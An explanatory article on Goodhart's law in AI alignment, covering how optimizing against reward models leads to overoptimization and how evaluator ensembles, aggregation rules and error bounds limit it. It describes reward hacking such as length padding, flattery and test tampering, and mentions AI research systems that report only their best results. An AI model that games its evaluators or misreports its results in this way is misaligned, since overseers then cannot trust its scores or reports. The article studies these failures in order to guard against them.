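# Multiple metrics and evaluator ensembles as protection against Goodhart's law in AI alignment

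## What problem are several metrics meant to solve?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. It matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, because nobody can write a formula for "helpful" or "honest". Developers instead train and select systems using scores that stand in for those qualities, and optimizing hard for high scores tends to find behavior that the scores overrate. One proposed protection is to use several scores instead of one, in the hope that they make different mistakes.

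Answer length is a simple example of this problem. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) started with a language model that answered open-ended questions in about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained it to earn higher scores from a second model, which had learned from 19,600 comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. After training, the answers averaged 230 tokens and the score had risen by 0.82. To measure how much of the gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. At equal length, the score rose by 0.02, about 2% of the total gain, and the rest came from writing longer answers.

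They then replaced the learned score with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. A panel of AI annotators preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, against 58% for the model trained on the learned score. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, however, about half of the gain was unrelated to length. A longer answer can also be a better one, since it has room for more information. But all three datasets in the study favored longer answers only slightly, while the scores from models trained on them correlated strongly with length.

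Developers have since tried to remove this bias, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five scoring models on school maths problems, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise correct answer (171 words on average) or a padded version of it (477 words). Length affected the scores of all five models. An older model scored padded answers higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this, scored them lower and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

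The target quality is what people actually want, such as helpfulness, and usually nobody can observe it directly. A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for it. An evaluator is anything that produces such a score. A reward model is an evaluator trained on preference data. It assigns each answer a number R, and training adjusts the numbers until exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) matches the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2. A judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. The policy is the system being optimized.

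Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy past the point where target quality begins to fall. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the evaluator's errors. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) expresses the error as a "proxy gap", the true value of an output minus its proxy score, and treats padding, flattery and tampering with tests as different ways to exploit that gap.

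Overoptimization is different from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model improves its score on new examples too, but the score doesn't capture what people wanted. Catching overoptimization therefore requires a different evaluator, because new questions marked by the same one would not reveal it.

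### Goodhart's law and its variants

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither wording explains why the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

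- Regressional Goodhart: a proxy equals the goal plus some error, so whoever selects for high scores also selects for large errors in the score's favour.
- Extremal Goodhart: optimization reaches unusual cases where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds, as when extra length helps up to a page and not beyond it.
- Causal Goodhart: someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between score and goal; informative answers tend to be long, but stretching an answer puts no information into it.
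- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent with goals of its own exploits the metric, as in the (possibly legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Several of these often operate at once. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional kind as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

### Where the pressure comes from

The simplest way to optimize against an evaluator is best-of-n: draw n answers from the model and keep the one with the highest score. Nothing about the model changes, but the answers that come out no longer follow its original distribution. Researchers measure the shift with the KL divergence,

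D(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over outputs y from π, of log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where π₀ is the original distribution and π the new one. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. OpenAI, in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, offers a way to picture it: if someone keeps drawing answers until one falls in a chosen set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's original probability. Three nats is therefore about as selective as insisting on one answer in twenty.

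For best-of-n, researchers long quoted the divergence as exactly log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most pick the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each possible output is so improbable that the n draws rarely include the same one twice.

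Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, best-of-n is an expensive way to apply a lot of pressure. Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the policy itself, step by step, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To keep the policy from wandering off, developers usually subtract a KL penalty and maximize

average reward − β · D(π ‖ π₀),

where a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. Lambert describes this as the most popular form of restraint, in use in most implementations as of 2026. The exact solution gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), with r the reward. So an answer with an undeserved high score still gains probability, only less of it when β is large.

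The length experiments support this. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, the policy moved less, but still mostly toward longer answers. Answers grew to 120 tokens instead of 230, but the gain in reward shrank from 0.82 to 0.20, and only 15% of that smaller gain was unrelated to length.

A third kind of pressure arises when a research team tries many training methods, scores each resulting model on a benchmark and keeps the winner, even if the benchmark is never used as a training signal. This is best-of-n applied to experiments instead of answers, and it gets stronger as experiments become easier to run. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents propose training methods and data to improve a model on several safety benchmarks simultaneously. Across ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what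 they want to hear), the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. The gains carried over to a held-out benchmark and to multi-turn audits of behaviour, which is evidence that the agents had not merely gamed the scores they were working on.

This kind of selection can also be hard for outsiders to detect. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tests whether a language model can detect AI research systems that try many models and report only those with the best test results. The detector caught 32% of such cases from the finished paper alone and 67% when it also had the logs and code. It wrongly flagged about a quarter of the honest cases in both conditions.

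### The rise and fall of the gold score

Measuring overoptimization requires some access to target quality, and collecting enough human ratings to trace a whole curve would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold evaluator, and treated its scores as the true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels as proxies. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and used the gold evaluator only to check the results.

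At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score, counted from zero at the start:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score improves early on, and β reflects how strongly further optimization reduces that improvement (this β is not the penalty weight above). In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value of zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested how well it extrapolated to n = 60,000.

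Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and brought no measurable gain in gold score at a given divergence. Lambert, however, holds that the penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be sensitive to the training settings, so the question looks open.

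Ordinary noise alone does not explain why the gold score falls instead of just leveling off. If quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, each extra point of proxy score still brings, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) of a point of real quality. This gain is small when the error is large, but it is never negative. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Their example is again length. Longer answers are better in the reward model's training data, and the model extrapolates this pattern to lengths where it no longer holds.

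Most of the work on ensembles grew out of this experiment, whose numbers come from models of the GPT-3 generation. The gold evaluator is itself a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason why the set-up might not carry over to real preferences. The gold curve will not show mistakes that the gold evaluator and the proxy share. The experiment also did not cover adversarial Goodhart, because Gao and colleagues judged their policies too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately.

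### Ensembles and portfolios

If one evaluator has exploitable errors, the natural next step is to add others, either as an ensemble or as a metric portfolio. An ensemble consists of several evaluators that judge the same quality, such as five reward models that all predict which answer people will find more helpful, each from a different training run or a different sample of the data. Lambert lists ensembles of reward models among the known ways to reduce overoptimization. A metric portfolio consists of measures that differ in what they measure or how they measure it, such as a check of the final answer against a key, a human rating and a test for flattery. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) argues for such portfolios outside AI. A university judging a scholar's contribution could replace a count of conferences attended with a combination of invitations, accepted papers, funding,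 research time and publications in leading journals. Each measure is flawed, but Manheim expects the combination to reduce some of the flaws.

Evaluator ensembles and multiple metrics address different failures. An ensemble can help when each evaluator estimates the right thing inaccurately. If all of them estimate the wrong thing, such as what impresses a hurried rater, combining them doesn't fix the problem, and only a different kind of measure can help.

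Using several metrics or evaluators does not avoid Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant remark in a footnote that multiple metrics follow dynamics similar to those of a single one. Training on several scores or ranking experiments by them requires a rule for combining them, and the combined score is another proxy with its own errors. Several metrics can still make those errors rarer or harder for optimization to reach.

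Evaluator ensembles and metric portfolios both rely on the assumption that an output that fools one member will not fool the rest. In a hypothetical example, each of three evaluators gives an undeserved high score to one answer in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, only one answer in a million fools all three, and a search through 10,000 answers will probably not find one. If all three make the same mistakes, the search will find about a hundred such answers, as many as it would with a single evaluator.

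Real reward models fall somewhere in between, and the five that Fein and colleagues tested show both cases. On length, the older model erred in one direction and several newer ones in the other, so averaging their scores would cancel at least part of the error. On confidence, all five erred in the same direction. Each scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began by admitting doubt, and their accuracy in picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the one that expressed doubt. Averaging their scores would not remove this bias toward confident answers. Scoring against an answer key would avoid it, because a key ignores tone, but most questions people ask a chatbot do not have one.

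## How can several scores be combined into one?

Suppose five reward models score the same answer for helpfulness. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both maximize a single number, so a developer has to choose an aggregation rule, a formula for combining the five scores into one. The rules differ in how they treat disagreement, so the choice hardly matters when the reward models agree.

Write R₁, …, R_k for the scores that k evaluators give to one answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, proposed the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty for training language models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tried the median and a penalty on the standard deviation. The formulas are:

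- Mean: μ = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k.
- Median: the middle score, once the scores are in order.
- Minimum, or worst-case optimization: the lowest of R₁, …, R_k.
- Variance penalty, or uncertainty-weighted optimization: μ − λσ², where σ² is the average of (Rᵢ − μ)² and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
- Standard-deviation penalty: μ − σ.

The mean lets errors in opposite directions cancel, but as Coste and colleagues point out, it isn't conservative. If one member of five overrates an answer by 10 points, the mean rises by 2, and an optimizer can exploit that. The median of five scores tolerates one or two extreme errors and fails only when three members err in the same direction. The minimum is stricter, because a single member that doesn't overrate the answer is enough to hold the combined score down. It also has no settings to tune.

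Both penalties lower an answer's combined score when the evaluators disagree about it. This helps against answers that exploit a flaw in one evaluator, which tend to get one very high score and several ordinary ones. Doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so with the variance penalty, a value of λ that worked for one set of reward models may be far too strong for another. Beyond these five rules, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) tests weights based on how the judges' scores vary together, which can reduce the influence of near-duplicate judges.

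### Putting the scores on one scale

These formulas only make sense if the scores share a scale, and reward models trained on preferences don't automatically share one. Such a model predicts people's choices from the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to its scores for every answer to a given prompt doesn't change its predictions. Training therefore leaves a constant C(x) undetermined for each prompt x, and two equally accurate models can end up with different constants. Eisenstein and colleagues call medians and minima "meaningless" in that situation.

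When scores are combined by taking the minimum, adding a constant to one model's scores can change which answer wins. For example, if model 1 gives answer A a 1 and answer B a 0, while model 2 gives A a 0 and B a 2, the minimum is 0 for both answers and they tie. Adding 10 to both of model 1's scores changes none of its predictions, but model 2's scores are now the lowest for both answers, so B wins by 2 to 0. If the 10 is added to model 2's scores instead, A wins by 1 to 0.

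The mean ranks B half a point above A in every case, because adding a constant to both answers' scores doesn't change the gap between them. The variance penalty is no safer than the minimum. With λ = 0.5, it ranks B higher after the first shift but A higher after the second, because it treats the difference between the two models' constants as disagreement.

Eisenstein and colleagues constrain the constant by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each preference pair, which pulls that sum toward zero. Reward models that learn from labels on single answers, such as whether a summary is factual, don't have this problem. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a similar convention for a method that trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The method sets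 each prompt's average reward to zero before taking the minimum over an ensemble.

Units can differ as well. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains a model on two signals, a vote among its own answers, which runs from 0 to 1, and a measure of its certainty, whose range depends on the size of its vocabulary. When the researchers combined the raw signals and then normalized the result, certainty dominated the gradient by about a factor of ten, and accuracy fell. They instead standardize each signal separately over the group of answers to one prompt:

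(R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Subtracting the group mean also removes C(x), but the resulting score is only relative to the group, so the best of eight bad answers gets a high score. If an evaluator's scores barely differ, dividing by their tiny standard deviation also inflates any noise in them.

A common scale also doesn't settle how much a point is worth. In an example from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), optimizing the raw reward makes a marginally better answer ten times more likely relative to a very good one, though a person would hardly notice the difference. The paper's method rescales rewards around a reference answer, which by default is at the 85th percentile of the original model's outputs. The new reward is linear below the reference, but gains shrink quickly above it, so the same improvement raises the relative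 probability by only 1%. This also limits how much one ensemble member can raise the mean, because wildly overrating an answer adds little more than rating it good.

Putting all scores on the same scale can give a poor evaluator as much influence as a good one. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which combines reward models for filling in missing parts of images, evens out the scales and variances of their scores. Dropping one unreliable model also improved its results, even though the remaining set was less diverse.

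### One formula behind several rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula:

effective reward = −b log E[exp(−r/b)].

Here r is the uncertain reward and E is the average over its possible values, which for an ensemble are the members' scores. Smaller values of b give a more cautious score.

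The formula is the solution to a game in which the k scores start as equally likely guesses at the true reward. An imaginary adversary shifts probability toward the low guesses to minimize the expected reward plus a penalty, which is b times the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the equal ones. The adversary's best move is to weight each score r in proportion to exp(−r/b), and the effective reward is the resulting minimum.

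When b is large, r/b is small, and exp(−r/b) is close to 1 − r/b + r²/(2b²). Averaging this, taking the logarithm to second order and multiplying by −b gives

μ − σ²/(2b).

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2b), and it is exact if the reward is normally distributed. As b grows further, the penalty shrinks to zero, leaving only the mean.

When b is small, the lowest score dominates the average of exp(−r/b) because its term is the largest. The average lies between exp(−min/b)/k and exp(−min/b), so the effective reward lies between the minimum and the minimum plus b log k, and it approaches the minimum as b goes to zero. The median is not a special case of this formula.

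Changing both minus signs in the cautious formula, −b log E[exp(−r/b)], to plus gives b log E[exp(r/b)], which raises an answer's score when the evaluators disagree about it. Hahami and colleagues derive this second version from a Bayesian argument that doesn't assume an adversary. The argument for the cautious version is that optimization against a faulty evaluator behaves somewhat like an adversary.

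### A worked example

Suppose four evaluators each give a bad answer a 2, and only the fifth marks it down for its flaw, giving it a −3. The table compares this case with one where a single score is unusually high and one where all the evaluators agree.

| Rule | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum | −3 | 2 | 2 |
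| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unified formula, b = 1 | −1.4 | 2.2 | 2 |

In the first case the variance is (4 × 1² + 4²)/5 = 4, so the penalized score is 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. Hahami and colleagues divide by k − 1 instead of k, which gives a variance of 5 and a score of −1.5. For the unified formula, the average of exp(−r) is (4e⁻² + e³)/5, or about 4.13, and the negative of its logarithm is about −1.4. The median is unaffected by the one dissenting score, so it is the worst of the five rules here.

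If the answer with five scores of 2 is also bad, every rule still gives it a 2, whatever the value of λ or b, because there is no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues show a real case in which all their reward models gave a positive rating to a long-winded reply that failed to respond to the user. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking lists of recommendations, subtracts a disagreement penalty from the mean of its reward models. Its developers describe the result as a conservative heuristic with no statistical guarantee, and note that it does not correct bias that all the models share.

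### How cautious should the rule be?

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set b equal to β, the weight of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, so that a developer has no separate λ to tune. For small ensembles they recommend the approximation μ − σ²/(2β) over the full formula, but they warn that it breaks down when β is small. With the scores 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 and β = 0.25, the full formula gives −2.6. The approximation gives −7, which is well below the lowest score, so no weighting of the five scores could justify it.

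Coste and colleagues used a much smaller penalty weight, β = 0.01, in some of their reinforcement learning runs. At that value, the approximation would give the example a score of −199, while the full formula would give almost exactly the minimum. Hahami and colleagues say that b and β play different roles and need not be equal, and the gap between these scores is a good reason to choose b separately.

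A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of its own uncertainty. With five members, the typical relative error of the variance estimate is √(2/4), or about 71%. Even a precise estimate helps only if evaluators disagree more where they are more often wrong. Standard preference training makes this harder to achieve because it turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label. Hahami and colleagues suggest keeping the annotators' confidence in the data and training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome.

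Taking the minimum score penalizes a good answer whenever one evaluator wrongly scores it low. Suppose each of five evaluators independently underrates a good answer 5% of the time. The minimum is too low if any one of them does, which happens 23% of the time, and with ten evaluators it happens 40% of the time. A systematic fault is worse. If one evaluator gives a −3 to every answer containing computer code, the minimum for those answers can never exceed −3, however high the other scores are. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that taking the minimum can reduce performance for this reason.

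The table's middle column shows how a variance penalty can lower the score of an unusual but good answer. The fifth evaluator might give it a 7 because only its training data included anything similar. The penalized score then falls from 2 to 1, lower than any of the five individual scores, because the penalty treats high outliers the same as low ones. The full unified formula does not have this defect, since raising one evaluator's score can never lower the total. It still removes most of the 7's effect, giving the answer 2.2 where the mean gives 3. No rule based only on the scores can distinguish a lone 7 that comes from insight from one that comes from an exploited flaw.

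### Dividing by uncertainty instead of subtracting it

Some newer methods try to keep the protection at a lower price. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward alone and put the uncertainty into the KL penalty. For each answer y they maximize

R(y) − σ²(y) · log [π(y)/π₀(y)],

averaged over the policy's answers, so the policy has less freedom to move where the evaluators disagree. They give the solution as proportional to π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/(βσ²(y))), where β again sets the overall strength of the restraint, and compare it with the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to weigh return against risk.

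That solution needs a correction, because adding a constant to every reward changes the formula's answer but not the problem itself. The full solution is π₀(y) · exp((R(y) − c)/(βσ²(y)) − 1), where c is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. As disagreement about a single answer grows, the exponent approaches −1, so the answer keeps about 37% of its original probability. A subtracted variance penalty can reduce that probability to zero. Good but unusual answers therefore still lose probability under this method, but less than they would under a variance penalty.

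Banerjee and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with an ensemble of ten reward models and a larger reward model as the gold evaluator. They trained 80 policies with the ordinary penalty and 80 with the variance-weighted one. The estimated risk of ending up worse than the original model fell from 29% to 5%, while the average gold score showed no significant change (0.31 against 0.34). Part of the drop in risk may come from a stronger penalty, because σ² replaced a fixed weight of 1 and the comparison did not hold the penalty's overall strength constant.

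They also ran the method with prompted judges, each of which gave a range of plausible scores for an answer. The risk fell in all six of those comparisons, from 36% to 7% in the best case. But the "true" reward was the midpoint of the same judge's range, so the judge's mistakes counted as truth. The theory has a similar gap because it assumes that each reward's error averages to zero, which leaves out any bias that all the rewards share.

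Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the score itself:

μ / (1 + λU),

where U combines the disagreement within an ensemble with the disagreement among human annotators. A subtracted penalty can turn a positive score negative, whereas this discount only shrinks it toward zero. The catch is that it shrinks negative scores toward zero too. With λU = 2, a score of −1 becomes −0.33, so disagreement makes a bad answer look better. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score assumes that μ is positive. For preference-trained reward models the sign depends on the arbitrary constant C(x), so a developer would have to fix that constant before using this rule.

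The main experiment used a 10 × 10 grid world with three traps that gave a tempting but misleading reward. An agent using the discount visited the traps 274 times, 93.6% fewer than the roughly 4,290 visits by a standard learning algorithm. The discount itself seems to matter, because in a separate comparison, measuring disagreement without acting on it cut trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5. Avoiding traps did not ensure that the agent did the task well. In another grid-world test, its average true return was −4.0, against −19.8 for the baseline, although reaching the goal earned 10. Singha also reports that training takes two to three times the resources, and warns that the discount may suppress useful exploration in fields such as scientific discovery.

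Singha simulated the three annotators in these experiments and programmed one to give erratic rewards at the traps. The annotators therefore disagreed exactly where the reward was misleading, which is the most favourable case for any rule that relies on disagreement.

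## How much does averaging protect against a search for high scores?

The protection averaging gives against best-of-n depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate and how many answers the search covers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, an August 2026 preprint by Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab, combines both factors in a single bound and compares several aggregation rules on real reward models.

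### How much error is left in the mean

Take one prompt and J judges whose scores already share a scale. Judge j gives an answer the score

R_j = q + b_j + e_j,

where q is target quality, b_j is a constant that the judge adds to every answer to this prompt, and e_j is an error that varies from answer to answer and averages zero over the answers the model tends to produce. As before, the constants don't affect which answer has the highest mean score. Only the varying errors do, and their mean is ē = (e₁ + … + e_J)/J.

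Let each e_j have variance s², and let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors (r is no longer a reward here). The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are J variances of s² and J(J−1) covariances that average rs², so

Var(ē) = [Js² + J(J−1)rs²] / J² = s²(1/J + (J−1)r/J).

With r = 0 the variance falls to s²/J, and with r = 1 it stays at s² however many judges vote. Dividing s² by this variance gives the effective number of judges,

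m = J / (1 + (J−1)r),

which is how many independent judges would have the same error variance when averaged. Five judges with r = 0.5 are worth 5/3, or 1.67. Ten are worth 1.82, and no panel with that correlation reaches 2, because m can't exceed 1/r. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling, but warns that it needn't hold for panels with a more complicated pattern of correlations. Low values do occur in practice: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports about two effective votes from nine language models.

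The formula also assumes all the judges are equally noisy, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. Suppose two independent judges have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Their mean has an error variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, half the judges' average variance of 5, so the effective number is 2. But the better judge alone has a variance of 1. A panel with a high effective number is more accurate than its average member, but may still be less accurate than its best member.

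### What a search does with the remaining error

Regressional Goodhart applies to a mean score too, so the option with the highest mean tends to be overrated, even if the scores are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where people choose the option with the highest estimated value and it then tends to disappoint. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

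Afrin and Shihab bound the effect for K candidates. They assume that large errors in the mean score are at least as rare as in a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, they assume the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that E[exp(λē)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. If the errors are normal, v is Var(ē). For other distributions, v can be larger than the variance, so measuring the variance isn't enough to establish the condition.

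The proof is short. Let M be the largest mean error among the K candidates. For any positive λ, exp(λM) is one of the K values exp(λē), so it can't exceed their sum. Since the exponential function is convex,

exp(λE[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] ≤ K exp(λ²v/2).

Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals

√(2v log K).

The winner's error can't exceed M, so on average its score overstates its quality by at most this amount, plus the average of the constants b_j. The candidates don't have to be independent, as the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) point out for the same theorem. For a guarantee that holds with 95% probability instead of on average, K becomes K/0.05.

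A similar argument bounds the quality lost when the search picks the wrong candidate. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best candidate, so if its quality is lower, its error must be higher by at least as much. The loss is therefore at most the difference between the largest and smallest errors, which averages no more than 2√(2v log K).

The table applies both bounds to a search through 1,000 candidates, with values in units of s. The two "expected" columns are exact if quality and error are independent and normal, and quality varies as much as a single judge's error. The expected overstatement follows from a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026). It is the product of the error's share of the score variance, the standard deviation of the score, and the average maximum of K standard normal draws (3.24 for K = 1,000).

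| Panel | Effective number | Bound on overstatement | Expected overstatement | Bound on lost quality | Expected lost quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| Five judges, r = 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| Five independent judges | 5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

Averaging five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 lowers the bound on overstatement by 23% compared with a single judge, while five independent judges would lower it by 55%. The bounds rank the panels correctly but are poor forecasts, especially of lost quality. Afrin and Shihab found the same in simulations with normally distributed errors, using up to eight judges and 32 candidates. Across 120 settings, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound.

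Even with one judge, the winner of 1,000 candidates in the normal case is 2.3s better than a typical answer, so this model doesn't reproduce the fall in the gold score that Gao and colleagues observed. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026) shows that the outcome of best-of-n depends on how the tail of the error compares with the tail of quality.

Selection can mislead even with only one candidate, if people keep it only when it appears to be an improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of a change that makes a system worse by one unit, measured with normal noise whose standard deviation is also one unit. The measurement is right on average, but when people accept the change because it looks beneficial, the measurement overstates the effect by an average of 1.53 units. The bound of √(2v log K) is zero for K = 1, so it does not cover this acceptance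 step.

### How much more searching an ensemble can withstand

For a single judge and K candidates, the bound on overstatement is √(2s² log K). An ensemble with effective number m has v = s²/m, so with K′ candidates its bound is √(2(s²/m) log K′). The two are equal when log K′ = m log K, or

K′ = K^m.

This relation follows from Afrin and Shihab's formula, though they don't state it. Five judges with r = 0.5 have the same bound at 1,000^(5/3) = 100,000 candidates as one judge has at 1,000. Five independent judges would have that bound at 10¹⁵ candidates, far more than anyone will sample.

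Correlation limits this gain, however large the panel is. At r = 0.5 the effective number of judges stays below 2, so adding judges can never fully offset an increase from 1,000 candidates to a million. At r = 0.1 it stays below 10. After the first few judges, a developer would usually gain more by finding judges with different errors than by adding more of the same kind.

K^m comes from comparing two upper bounds, so the actual errors may match at a different number of candidates. In the table's normal case, the five correlated judges would need somewhat under a million candidates to overstate the winner as much as one judge does at 1,000. The comparison also assumes that the errors stay sub-Gaussian much further into the tail. A developer who has checked the scores of a few thousand answers knows little about an error that occurs once in 100,000.

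Going from 1,000 to 100,000 candidates raises KL divergence only from 5.9 to 10.5 nats, an increase that reinforcement learning can cover with further training. The proof allows a search that uses earlier scores to choose new candidates, but only if each new candidate's error still averages zero and has the same tail bound, given the results so far. Training steadily moves a policy toward answers that the judges score highly, including those they overrate. Afrin and Shihab say this can break the condition, so they claim no guarantee for unrestricted training.

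### Why agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right

A developer who wants to use these formulas needs to know r, or at least Var(ē). Disagreement between the judges may look like a way to estimate it, but disagreement measures something else. For any single answer, a result by Krogh and Vedelsby from 1994, which *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) generalizes, gives

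squared error of the mean = average squared error of the judges − disagreement,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. It therefore equals the advantage of the mean over a typical judge. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses the identity to explain why models that disagree make better forecasts when averaged. But identical errors produce no disagreement, however large they are, while errors of 3, 0 and −3 produce a lot of it and leave the mean exactly right.

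To see how little this reveals about a whole panel, split each judge's error into a shared part c and an individual part u_j, all independent of one another. For J judges with equal constants,

- the error variance of the mean is Var(c) + Var(u)/J;
- the expected disagreement is Var(u)(J−1)/J.

Shared error increases the error variance of the mean but doesn't affect the expected disagreement between judges. With five judges and Var(u) = 0.5, the expected disagreement is 0.4 whatever the value of Var(c). The error variance of the mean is 0.1 if there is no shared error, 0.6 if Var(c) = 0.5, and 10.1 if Var(c) = 10.

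More elaborate statistics can't solve the problem, because the scores don't contain the missing information. Choose any function h of the answer that averages zero over the candidates. Now imagine that true quality is q + h instead of q, and that every judge's error is e_j − h instead of e_j. Each score is then

(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j,

exactly as before. The disagreement and every other quantity computed from the scores are also the same, but the mean error has changed from ē to ē − h. So the scores alone can't distinguish the two situations.

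For example, h could measure length. In one world, people like long answers and the judges reward length correctly. In the other, people don't care about length and all the judges overrate long answers by the same amount. The judges give identical scores in both worlds, so no number of scores could show which world is real. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) similarly concludes that removing a judge's bias from pairwise comparisons depends on which answers the judge compares, and that collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help.

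Medicine has a similar problem when no perfect test for a disease exists. Three yes-or-no tests produce eight possible patterns of results, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The prevalence of the disease and the two error rates of each test already make seven unknowns, so these numbers are enough to estimate them only if the tests err independently. Tests often don't, for instance when they measure the same biomarker. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that ignoring this dependence biases the estimated accuracy. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, added a term for dependence to the standard model and found that the data no longer determined a unique answer.

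*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses extra assumptions to separate quality from the judges' shared biases without any correct labels. One is that few pairs of judges are directly linked once quality and the shared biases are accounted for. The version for continuous scores then treats the strongest pattern shared across the judges as quality. Across 12 public benchmarks, *CARE* reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores.

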